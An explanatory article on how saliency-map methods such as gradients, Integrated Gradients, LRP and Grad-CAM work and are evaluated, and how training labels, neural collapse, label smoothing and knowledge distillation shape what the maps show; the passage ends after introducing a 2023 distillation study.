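# How Training Labels and Losses Shape What Saliency Maps Show

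## What a saliency map shows and how it is judged

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled photographs, and their scores don't show which parts of a picture produced them. The usual tool for this is a saliency map (also called an attribution map or heatmap), which estimates how much each region contributed to one chosen score and displays the estimates as colours over the picture. Engineers use saliency maps to trace a network's mistakes and look for bias in a dataset. In medicine, a map can help a doctor find the part of a scan behind a result.

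A training photograph shows a junco, a small grey songbird, on a branch in a snowy garden, and its label is the single word "junco". The label does not require the saliency map for "junco" to cover the bird, though most people would expect it to. The word gives no location and doesn't even specify whether it names the bird or the branch. A network that predicted "junco" from the pale bill alone, or from the snow, would fit the label equally well, and an accurate map of that network would mark whichever it used.

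From here on, the semantic content of a map means the nameable thing in the image that the map covers, such as the whole bird, its bill, the branch or the snow. Labels and losses affect this content only through the trained weights.

### Labels, logits and the loss

A typical classifier has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone turns the image into features. In a ResNet-18, one of the networks trained in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026), these features form a coarse grid with 512 numbers at each position. The network averages the grid over its positions, and the head, here a single linear layer, turns the 512 averages into one raw score per class, called the logit and written $z_c$ for class $c$. Researchers often freeze a trained backbone's weights and train only a new head on top, which they call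 a probe.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

The label enters as a one-hot vector $t$, with 1 for "junco" and 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy (CE) loss compares the two:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_c t_c \log p_c$$

Since every $t_c$ but one is zero, the sum collapses to $-\log p_{\text{junco}}$. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.99 about 0.01. Training can lower it by raising the junco logit or by lowering the others, and no term in it refers to a place in the picture. (Binary cross-entropy, BCE, instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.)

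Most saliency methods explain the logit, although the training loss is computed from probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to generate images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's softmax probability just by lowering the logits of the other classes.

### Computing the map

The methods below are all post-hoc, meaning they run on a trained network without changing it. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Probe* that this practice assumes a method will work equally well however the network was trained, and they dispute that assumption.

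The oldest and simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the logit $z_c$ near the image by a linear function whose slopes are the derivatives $\partial z_c / \partial x$. Each pixel's value in the map is the largest absolute slope across its three colour channels. The map highlights the pixels where a small change would move the logit most, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

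Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel, $x \odot \partial z_c/\partial x$. In a linear model, this is the feature's weight times its value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the score.

Gradients have a weakness that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a network of one variable. Let $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the real input:

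$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope from 0 to 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives the full credit of 1. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also shares out a total. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score and pass it back one layer at a time, keeping the sum constant. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ sends each of its inputs $i$ a share in proportion to what that input contributed:

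$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight from $i$ to $k$. Keeping the sum constant does not guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that does so but gives every pixel the same sign, so the map cannot show some pixels as evidence for the class and others as evidence against it. They therefore present LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can meet.

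Class activation maps (CAMs) stay at the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer. In the networks of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the head acts directly on pooled feature maps, so one can swap the order of summation. With $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ for the head's weight from that feature to class $c$:

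$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad z_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

The map is the logit laid out over the grid (often 14×14) and enlarged to the size of the photograph. The influence of training is plainer here than in any other method because the formula includes the head weights.

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks without that architecture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the head weight by the average gradient of the logit over the feature map, and keep only the positive part of the result:

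$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is again the $k$-th feature map, and $Z$ is the number of grid positions. On a network that allows CAM, the two maps are the same except for a constant factor and the final ReLU.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Suppose the junco classifier relies on snow to identify the bird. A saliency map that highlights the snow is then correct, though nearly everyone who sees it will think it is wrong. They would prefer a map that neatly highlights the bird, even though it would misrepresent what the network uses.

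*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A saliency map is plausible if it agrees with what people mark as relevant, usually an object's outline or a box around it. It is faithful if it agrees with what the output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg write about language models, but their rules also apply to saliency maps. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because people who could already tell how the model works would not need an explanation. The tests should not use human-made gold labels either, because these record what the model *ought* to do. By that standard, an overlap score against object boxes measures only plausibility, though papers often present it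 as a measure of general "quality".

They also caution that a heatmap can be faithful only if parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. Since any explanation simplifies, none can be strictly faithful, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. It did well on held-out search images but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender as a cue. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. The original maps would still have counted as successes if scored against boxes around people, because the face is part of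 the person, so a good localisation score does not rule out a bad cue inside the object.

Some recent work tests the model and the map separately. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammogram classifiers, first tests whether the classifier uses the lesion. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, measures how far the score drops, and subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. It then tests the map, without reference to the lesion, by checking whether removing the most salient pixels lowers the score more than removing the least salient ones. If the classifier fails the lesion test but the map passes the pixel test, the map is correctly showing what the classifier relies on, even though that isn't the lesion. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also reports the two kinds of score side by side, because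 annotations mark where a target is, not what evidence a model used.

### Measures against an annotation

The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of a map lies on the named object. The rest of the map does not affect the score.

The grid pointing game needs no annotation beyond the class labels. Researchers tile $n \times n$ images of different classes into a mosaic, compute the map for one of the classes, and measure how much of it falls in the right tile. Only positive attribution counts. If $P_j$ is the total of it over all the pixels of tile $j$, the score for tile $i$ in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) is

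$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n^2}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and an evenly spread map scores $1/n^2$, or 0.11 on a 3×3 grid. The measure assumes that no tile holds evidence for another tile's class, which can be false. In a mosaic with two breeds of dog, features of one dog influenced the other's logit, so a map with some weight in the "wrong" tile may have been faithful. The game tests whether a map separates one class from another, but not whether it highlights the object itself. The whole tile counts as correct, so a map on the snow behind the junco scores as well as a map on the junco.

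The energy pointing game uses the same fraction but takes the object's bounding box as the region. This distinguishes the bird from the snow, but only roughly, because the box includes some background. A uniform map scores the share of the picture that the box fills, so a score of 0.6 is poor for a bird that fills most of the frame and very good for a distant one.

MaxBoxAccV2 measures how well a map captures the object's full extent. To turn a map into a box, Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The result depends heavily on the threshold, so MaxBoxAccV2 tries all thresholds. It counts a hit when a box from the map overlaps a true box by enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each required overlap (30%, 50% and 70%), it uses the threshold with the highest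 hit rate over the whole dataset, then averages the three hit rates. A map confined to the bird's head would succeed in the pointing game but score poorly on MaxBoxAccV2.

### Measures against the model

Pixel deletion removes pixels from most to least salient and tracks the class probability. If the map is faithful, the probability drops quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. Insertion restores pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a large area is good. Some versions of deletion remove the *least* salient pixels first, which makes a slow decline the good result, so the removal order needs checking in each paper.

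Average drop keeps only the highlighted region. If $p_i$ is the class probability for the full image $i$ and $o_i$ the probability for the masked one, then over $N$ images

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, p_i - o_i)}{p_i}$$

and lower is better.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses deletion, insertion and average drop to test saliency maps of a hand-sign classifier on 200 images. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM order gave an area under the curve of 0.081, against 0.211 for random order, and inserting them gave 0.888 against 0.605, so the maps found pixels that matter to the classifier. A variant, Grad-CAM++, produced maps that fit more tightly around the fingers, but showing the classifier only those regions gave an average drop in confidence of 97.40%. The paper concludes that the sharper maps are less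 faithful. This is probably right for a network that gathers evidence from the whole hand, but average drop also favours wide maps by construction, since a map that covers the entire image has a drop of zero.

A more basic problem with all such tests is that an image with patches removed resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that a score may fall just because the input looks strange. They found no empirical test that could distinguish the effects of unusual inputs, a faulty model and a faulty saliency method, so they turned to axioms. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the choices that can change the result: the size of the removed patches, what fills them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. In comparisons between training losses, networks that handle unfamiliar images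 better may make the test more reliable without producing more faithful maps, as Arrighi and colleagues concede about their own favourable deletion scores.

Selvaraju and colleagues used a milder check, masking patches of the image and comparing the resulting changes in score with the map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, neither of which is high.

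### Scrambling the labels

A saliency map can reveal what labels do to a network only if the map changes when the labels change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by training networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), then training the same architectures again after randomly permuting all the training labels. Each network had to exceed 95% accuracy on its training set. A network trained on permuted labels can do this only by memorising, and its accuracy on new images stays at chance. The researchers then computed maps for both networks on the same test images and compared them by eye and by rank correlation.

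Input gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially (SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image). Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values at each ReLU during the backward pass, still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. In Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps, many values switched sign but the digit remained clearly visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

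The last two methods multiply by the input, which is zero in an MNIST background. Their maps are therefore zero there whatever the network has learned, and can only cover the digit. Some forms of LRP reduce to Input×Gradient in ReLU networks without bias terms, so they have the same problem.

A companion test took a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, and replaced its weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. For a test image of a junco, the bird's shape was still recognisable in the Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The Guided Backpropagation map did not change at all. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to edge detectors, which trace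 outlines with no model and no training data. The outline of the bird would look the same for a network that had learned nothing about juncos, so although it looks like an explanation of "junco", it cannot show what effect one-hot labels, or any others, have had.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, isolated the multiplier's effect by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $(x - x')$. On MNIST with scrambled labels, the version with the factor still showed the digit, while the version without it looked random. But for BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the word scores from the scrambled-label model looked clearly different from the originals. They explain this in discussing the companion weight test, where even the version with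 the multiplier changed. A word's score, they argue, is a sum over many embedding dimensions, in which the multiplier's effects tend to cancel. The label comparisons are visual and rest on few examples, but they agree with the arithmetic.

Scrambling the labels is an extreme change, so a method that passes the test might still miss a subtler one, such as a softer target or a different loss. The failures also depend on the images. When the image was a single digit on a black background, the map had nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed two objects in each image, a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. The maps then covered whichever object determined the label, and they looked different from the maps of an untrained network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test as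 well as the plain gradient did.

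## How one-hot labels and softer targets shape a classifier's features

A label reaches a network's weights only through the derivatives of the loss. For cross-entropy these are simple. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives, for any target whose entries sum to one,

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_c t_c z_c + \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_c$ is $-t_c$. The derivative of the second is $\exp(z_c)/\sum_k \exp(z_k)$, which is $p_c$ again. So

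$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_c} = p_c - t_c$$

and a training step pushes a logit up when the predicted probability is below the target and down when it is above.

### One training step

Suppose a network classifies images as junco, chickadee (another small bird) or truck, and a junco photograph produces logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting the one-hot target (1, 0, 0) gives derivatives of −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09.

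Write $h$ for the vector of pooled features and $w_c$ for the head's weights for class $c$, so that $z_c = w_c \cdot h$ if we ignore the bias. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_c$ is then $(p_c - t_c)\,h$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one step changes the head by

$$\Delta w_{\text{junco}} = 0.33\,\eta h, \quad \Delta w_{\text{chickadee}} = -0.24\,\eta h, \quad \Delta w_{\text{truck}} = -0.09\,\eta h$$

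Each weight changes in proportion to the feature it multiplies. If a junco photograph produces strong features for both a pale bill and snow, the junco weights for both go up. Snowy photographs of chickadees will lower the snow weight again, but if the dataset has snow only behind juncos, no photograph will lower it.

The same step changes the features, by way of the backbone. The derivative with respect to $h$ is $\sum_c (p_c - t_c)\,w_c$, and because the three coefficients sum to zero, the direction in which training moves $h$ can be written as

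$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial h} = 0.24\,(w_{\text{junco}} - w_{\text{chickadee}}) + 0.09\,(w_{\text{junco}} - w_{\text{truck}})$$

So the features move only along differences between the weights of two classes. Both birds have feathers, so the weights on a feather feature are similar for junco and chickadee and nearly cancel in the first bracket. They don't cancel in the second, but that bracket is multiplied by the probability of "truck", which soon falls close to zero. After that, the loss does very little to strengthen the feather feature, even though feathers cover most of the bird.

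The pooled vector is an average over the $N$ positions of the feature grid, $h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f(x,y)$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $f(x,y)$ is the same vector, $\frac{1}{N}\,\partial L/\partial h$, at every position, whether the cell is over the bird or the snow. In earlier layers, the gradient varies by position because a ReLU passes it back only where its unit was active. Training therefore tends to build on responses that the photograph already produces, wherever in the picture they occur.

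Very different class activation maps can give the same cross-entropy loss. Suppose a map of a junco photograph has four cells, with the bill in the first, the body in the second and snow in the other two. With average pooling, the junco logit is the mean of the four values, so a logit of 2 can come from (8, 0, 0, 0), (4, 4, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 4, 4). If the other logits are unchanged, the loss and its derivatives at the logits are the same in all three cases. A whole training set narrows the options, because a cue has to work on most of the photographs. But when several cues work equally well, the cross-entropy is no lower for the one a person would name.

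### Neural collapse

The probability of the correct class never quite reaches 1, so the derivatives don't vanish once the network gets every training photograph right. Training usually continues past that point, and the pooled features then tend to settle into a regular pattern, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and named neural collapse. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews its four properties, NC1 to NC4. A small example illustrates them, with two-dimensional features and three classes: husky, malamute (a very similar sled dog) and truck.

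NC1 is the loss of variation within a class. Three husky photographs might have the features (1.02, 0.03), (0.97, −0.02) and (1.01, −0.01), all very close to their mean of (1, 0). The usual measure compares this scatter with the spread of the class means:

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

$K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure is about 0.0006 if all three classes scatter as little as the huskies, and zero under complete collapse.

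NC2 concerns the class means themselves. Measured from the overall mean $\mu_G$, they all have the same length, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that $K$ vectors can share:

$$\cos(\mu_k - \mu_G,\ \mu_{k'} - \mu_G) = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. If the husky mean is at (1, 0), the other two are at (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair is 1.73 apart, so the husky mean is as far from the malamute mean as from the truck mean. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cosine would be about −0.001, so any two class means would be nearly at right angles.

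Under NC3, the head weights point in the same directions as the class means. If the weights are four times as long as the means, a husky photograph has logits of 4, −2 and −2 and probabilities of 0.995, 0.0025 and 0.0025. The two wrong classes get the same probability even though one of them is a dog. NC4 follows from NC3, so the class with the highest logit is the one whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

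The exponentials in the softmax produce the equal spacing. Two wrong logits of 0 add 2 to the denominator, while wrong logits of 1 and −1 add about 3.1, so uneven wrong logits give a higher loss. Kothapalli gives Wojtowytsch and colleagues' exact solution for networks whose logit vector has length at most $R$. The loss is lowest when the correct logit is $R\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$ and every other logit is $-R/\sqrt{K(K-1)}$. For three classes and $R = 1$, the logits are 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41.

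Much of this theory uses an "unconstrained features" model, which leaves out the images and treats the pooled features as free variables that the optimiser can place anywhere. Zhu and colleagues supported this model with an experiment on random labels, which suggests that collapse can happen whatever the images contain. A collapsed network may therefore not have learned what a husky looks like.

Real networks collapse to varying degrees. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured collapse layer by layer in three architectures and found that it generally strengthens with depth. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the variation within classes did not shrink significantly during training, even though they trained with squared error, which produces stronger collapse than cross-entropy.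 *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) examines the pattern of connections between units within a layer, modelled on the connection maps of brain imaging. By that measure, each class becomes more variable late in training, and the class averages are not equally spaced.

Researchers also disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training set. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites one group that saw it only on training images and another that found it on test images and even on new classes. This matters for saliency maps because people mostly compute them for new images.

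Neural collapse describes the pooled feature vector rather than the grid, so its implications for a class activation map have to be inferred. If collapse is complete, every husky photograph has the same pooled features and therefore the same husky logit, so its husky map has the same total. Suppose the dog fills 50 of 100 cells in a close-up and 10 in a distant shot. For the totals to match, each cell over the distant dog must respond five times as strongly, or the background must make up the difference. Collapse is compatible with either. The malamute and truck maps of a husky photograph must also have equal totals, but the malamute map could still be positive over the ears if it is negative somewhere else.

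### What survives within a class

Under NC1, the variation within a class becomes small. Yang and colleagues asked whether the remaining variation is noise. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs (airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, deer with truck), then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it classified every training image correctly. By the standard measures, the network's features had collapsed into five equally spaced clusters.

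Each of those clusters still had two parts. The average squared distance between the features of two dog photographs was smaller than that between a dog and an airplane, although both had the same label. This difference remained after 1,000 passes through the data. To measure how much information had survived, Yang and colleagues compressed the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours together, and split each merged class into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm. They then trained a linear probe on the ten recovered labels. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten original labels.

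A companion experiment did the reverse, splitting each class at random into two. Early in training the features formed ten clusters, matching the real classes, and later they formed twenty, matching the arbitrary labels. Both experiments used small images, and the supporting proof covers only a network with one hidden layer on artificial data. Still, the experiments are good evidence that labels alone don't determine the last-layer features.

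So cross-entropy does not reward features that the labels don't use, but it does not reliably remove them either. This suggests (again as an inference) that a saliency map can reflect fewer features than the backbone encodes. The head trained with "airplane or dog" as a single class does not have to distinguish airplanes from dogs. A new head on the same frozen backbone can use the difference, and its maps may then mark different regions of the same photograph.

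### Patches that play the same role

Saliency maps assign values to locations in an image, so work on local features is more directly relevant to them than work on pooled vectors. *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023) studies the idea that a network gives the same features to anything that plays the same role in the task. In its opening example, two patches of grass may differ in every pixel and still have nearly identical features, because the difference is irrelevant to the label. Neural collapse refers to whole images of one class sharing a representation, while feature collapse refers to patches sharing one, and these patches can come from images of different classes.

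Laurent and colleagues tested the idea on artificial sentences, where roles are easy to define. The vocabulary had 1,200 words in three groups (vegetables, dairy and meat). Each of 1,000 classes specified which group each word in a 15-word sentence came from, so "carrot" and "leek" were interchangeable. They trained a small linear network with cross-entropy on five sentences per class. The 1,200 word vectors gathered at three points, one for each group, and the network classified every test sentence correctly.

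When some words were much more common than others, the vectors within a group still pointed the same way, but those for common words were longer. Test accuracy with five sentences per class fell to 45%. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales each word vector to a standard size, restored both the collapse and the perfect accuracy. Laurent and colleagues also prove that collapse occurs, but only for very large samples and under symmetry assumptions that no photo collection meets.

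If image networks behave in the same way, which these experiments do not test, patches with the same role in the task would have identical features. The value of a class activation map at a position is $w_c \cdot f(x,y)$, so those patches would also have identical values, and the map's boundaries would follow roles in the task rather than the outlines of objects. A junco's bill and back would appear as one region only if they were equally useful for telling juncos from the other classes, and snow would be part of that region if it were equally useful too.

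### Smoothed labels

One-hot training approaches equal spacing gradually. Label smoothing builds it into the target. It takes a small amount $\varepsilon$, usually 0.1, and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$t_c^{\text{LS}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,t_c + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With 1,000 classes the target becomes 0.9001 for the named class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The derivative is still prediction minus target, but it can now reach zero. It does so when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by

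$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K}$$

which here is about 9.1. With one-hot targets there is no such stopping point, and the gap can keep growing.

The word "every" in that condition is what removes similarity. A husky photograph meets it only if "malamute" and "truck" have the same logit. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, explain the geometry by treating the head weights $w_c$ as a template for class $c$. The squared distance from the features to the template is

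$$\|h - w_c\|^2 = h\cdot h - 2\,h\cdot w_c + w_c\cdot w_c$$

The first term is the same for all classes and the last is usually about the same, so equal logits mean roughly equal distances. Smoothing therefore pulls each example towards its own class's template and keeps it about equally far from the other classes' templates.

Müller and colleagues checked this in an ImageNet network by projecting features onto the plane through the templates for toy poodle, miniature poodle and tench (a fish). After one-hot training, the two poodle clusters lay close together, and examples varied continuously in how close they were to the tench. After training with smoothed labels, the poodles lay along an arc at an almost constant distance from the tench template, and they describe the information about how much each poodle resembles a tench as "virtually erased". Accuracy was 80.9% in both cases, so it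 would not have revealed the change on its own.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, reproduced the picture and interpreted it differently. They argue that smoothing mostly removes the resemblance between very different classes, which hardly matters because a poodle is easy to tell from a fish. The two poodle clusters became tighter and moved apart, which should make the two kinds of poodle easier to distinguish. The two interpretations are compatible, because pushing similar classes apart may help a classifier but also reduces what their features have in common.

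### Learning from a teacher's outputs

Distillation keeps the soft target and replaces the uniform part with the output of another network. A large trained network, the teacher, processes the photograph, and a smaller network, the student, learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the label. With $z^t$ and $z^s$ for the teacher's and student's logits and $\sigma$ for the softmax, a common form of the loss is

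$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}(t, p^s) + \alpha T^2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\sigma(z^t/T)\,\|\,\sigma(z^s/T)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the one-hot label. The temperature $T$ flattens both distributions, which raises the small probabilities. This also makes the derivatives smaller, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for that.

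Suppose the teacher has logits of 6, 4 and −2 for husky, malamute and truck on a husky image. Its probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003 at $T=1$, and 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 at $T=4$. Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would give 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03. If the student assigns 0.05 to malamute, training on the one-hot label lowers the malamute logit, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit is 0.05. With the teacher's output at $T=1$ as the target, the derivative is −0.07, so training raises the logit and moves the image's features towards the malamute weights. This strengthens features that the two breeds share, which the one-hot label would not do.

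A teacher can pass on such similarities only if it has them. Müller and colleagues trained a teacher on handwritten digits with one-hot labels and dropout (switching off random units during training). Its test error was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothed labels had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. They attribute this to label smoothing erasing the similarities. Shen and colleagues dispute that this holds generally, because in their experiments, including ones on ImageNet, students of smoothed teachers did as well or better. Chandrasegaran and colleagues later found that the outcome depends on temperature. Smoothed teachers worked at low temperatures but reduced their students' accuracy at high ones.

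Because the two losses look alike, some researchers regard distillation as a learned form of label smoothing. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, tested this on four text tasks by measuring the trained models' uncertainty. Smoothing always raised uncertainty, whereas a larger teacher lowered it. On the task of deciding whether two sentences were paraphrases, the average entropy was 0.11 with one-hot labels, 0.69 with smoothing and 0.05 with distillation. These results refute a simple equivalence, but they are weak evidence about class similarity because three of the four tasks have only two classes and so only one wrong answer.

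Xue, Song and colleagues (2021) give more direct evidence on that point in *KDExplainer*. They built a student network from many small blocks and kept only the strongest connection into each, which left a tree. After distillation on CIFAR-10, the vehicle classes shared one branch and the animals occupied others. With one-hot or smoothed labels, the trees were larger and grouped the classes less sensibly.

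### Saliency maps of distilled networks

A student can match its teacher's logits and still produce different saliency maps because, as the four-cell grid showed, the same logit can come from different places. *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation* (Alharbi, Vu and Thai, 2021) reports that conventional distillation can leave the two networks' explanations inconsistent, and proposes training the student on the teacher's explanations as well.

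In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) measured where a distilled student's maps fall. The teacher was a ResNet-152, and the student was a ResNet-34, about a third of the size. Both classified ImageNet images. Czufarow and Babin started the student from pretrained weights and trained it for 15 more epochs (passes through the data) under each of five combinations of $T$ and $\alpha$. They then computed Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM maps on VOC2012, a photo collection with hand-drawn object outlines. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation to get pixel-level detail.

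They scored each map in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total relevance that lies inside the object's outline. If the outline contains K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest-valued pixels that lie inside it. The results follow, with the best value among the distilled students in italics.

| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Grad-CAM mass | Grad-CAM rank | Guided mass | Guided rank |
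|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 73.3% | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| $T=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ | 74.0% | *0.097* | 0.099 | 0.185 | *0.215* |
| $T=4$, $\alpha=0.5$ | 73.3% | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| $T=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ | 73.4% | 0.084 | 0.096 | 0.185 | 0.181 |
| $T=4$, $\alpha=0.1$ | *74.0%* | 0.095 | *0.101* | *0.186* | 0.213 |
| $T=4$, $\alpha=0.9$ | 71.6% | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.159 |

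Guided Grad-CAM's mass score fell below the undistilled baseline in all five settings, by 8% to 21%. Its rank score fell in three settings and rose by about 5% in the other two, where the student's brightest pixels lay on the object slightly more often but a smaller share of the map's total attribution did. Czufarow and Babin's conclusion that fine-grained attribution fell in every setting is therefore true of the mass score but not the rank score.

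They also conclude that $\alpha$ matters much more than $T$, but their figures support this for only two of the four scores. Raising $T$ from 1 to 4 lowered Guided Grad-CAM's rank score from 0.215 to 0.172, a larger drop than raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.9 caused. Their evidence that a heavy weight on the teacher was bad for everything, including accuracy, does seem solid.

The coarse maps are harder to interpret because the undistilled baseline differs between experiments. In a second set of experiments, which paired three teachers with four students, the undistilled ResNet-34 has the same accuracy but a Grad-CAM mass of 0.063 instead of 0.092. Relative to this lower baseline, distillation from the ResNet-152 appears to raise the mass by 32%, to 0.083, though almost the same value is a 10% loss in the table above. Guided Grad-CAM's mass drops relative to both baselines, but not for every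 architecture. It rose by about a third for EfficientNet-B0, another compact convolutional network. A small vision transformer improved on all four scores with the ResNet-152 as its teacher, but lost more than half of its Guided Grad-CAM mass with a larger transformer as its teacher.

The teacher may not explain the whole drop, because Czufarow and Babin describe no control student that trained for the same 15 epochs on one-hot labels alone. Training with $\alpha = 0.1$ came close to that, and the mass score still fell by 8%, so some of the drop may be due to the extra training. The scores also measure only plausibility, and they are low even by that standard, since a perfectly even map would score above 0.1 on any object that fills more than a tenth of the picture. Guided Backpropagation supplies the fine detail, but its map of a junco did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised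 the network's weights.

Han, Kim and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in an earlier paper, *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability* (ICML 2023). They argue that distillation makes a network more interpretable by passing on information about which classes are similar. If "husky" and "malamute" both have high targets on every sled-dog photograph, the student should learn what such dogs have in common, and its features should cover more of the dog. The researchers trained ResNet-18 students from scratch for 100 epochs, with a ResNet-34 as the teacher, and averaged the results of three runs.

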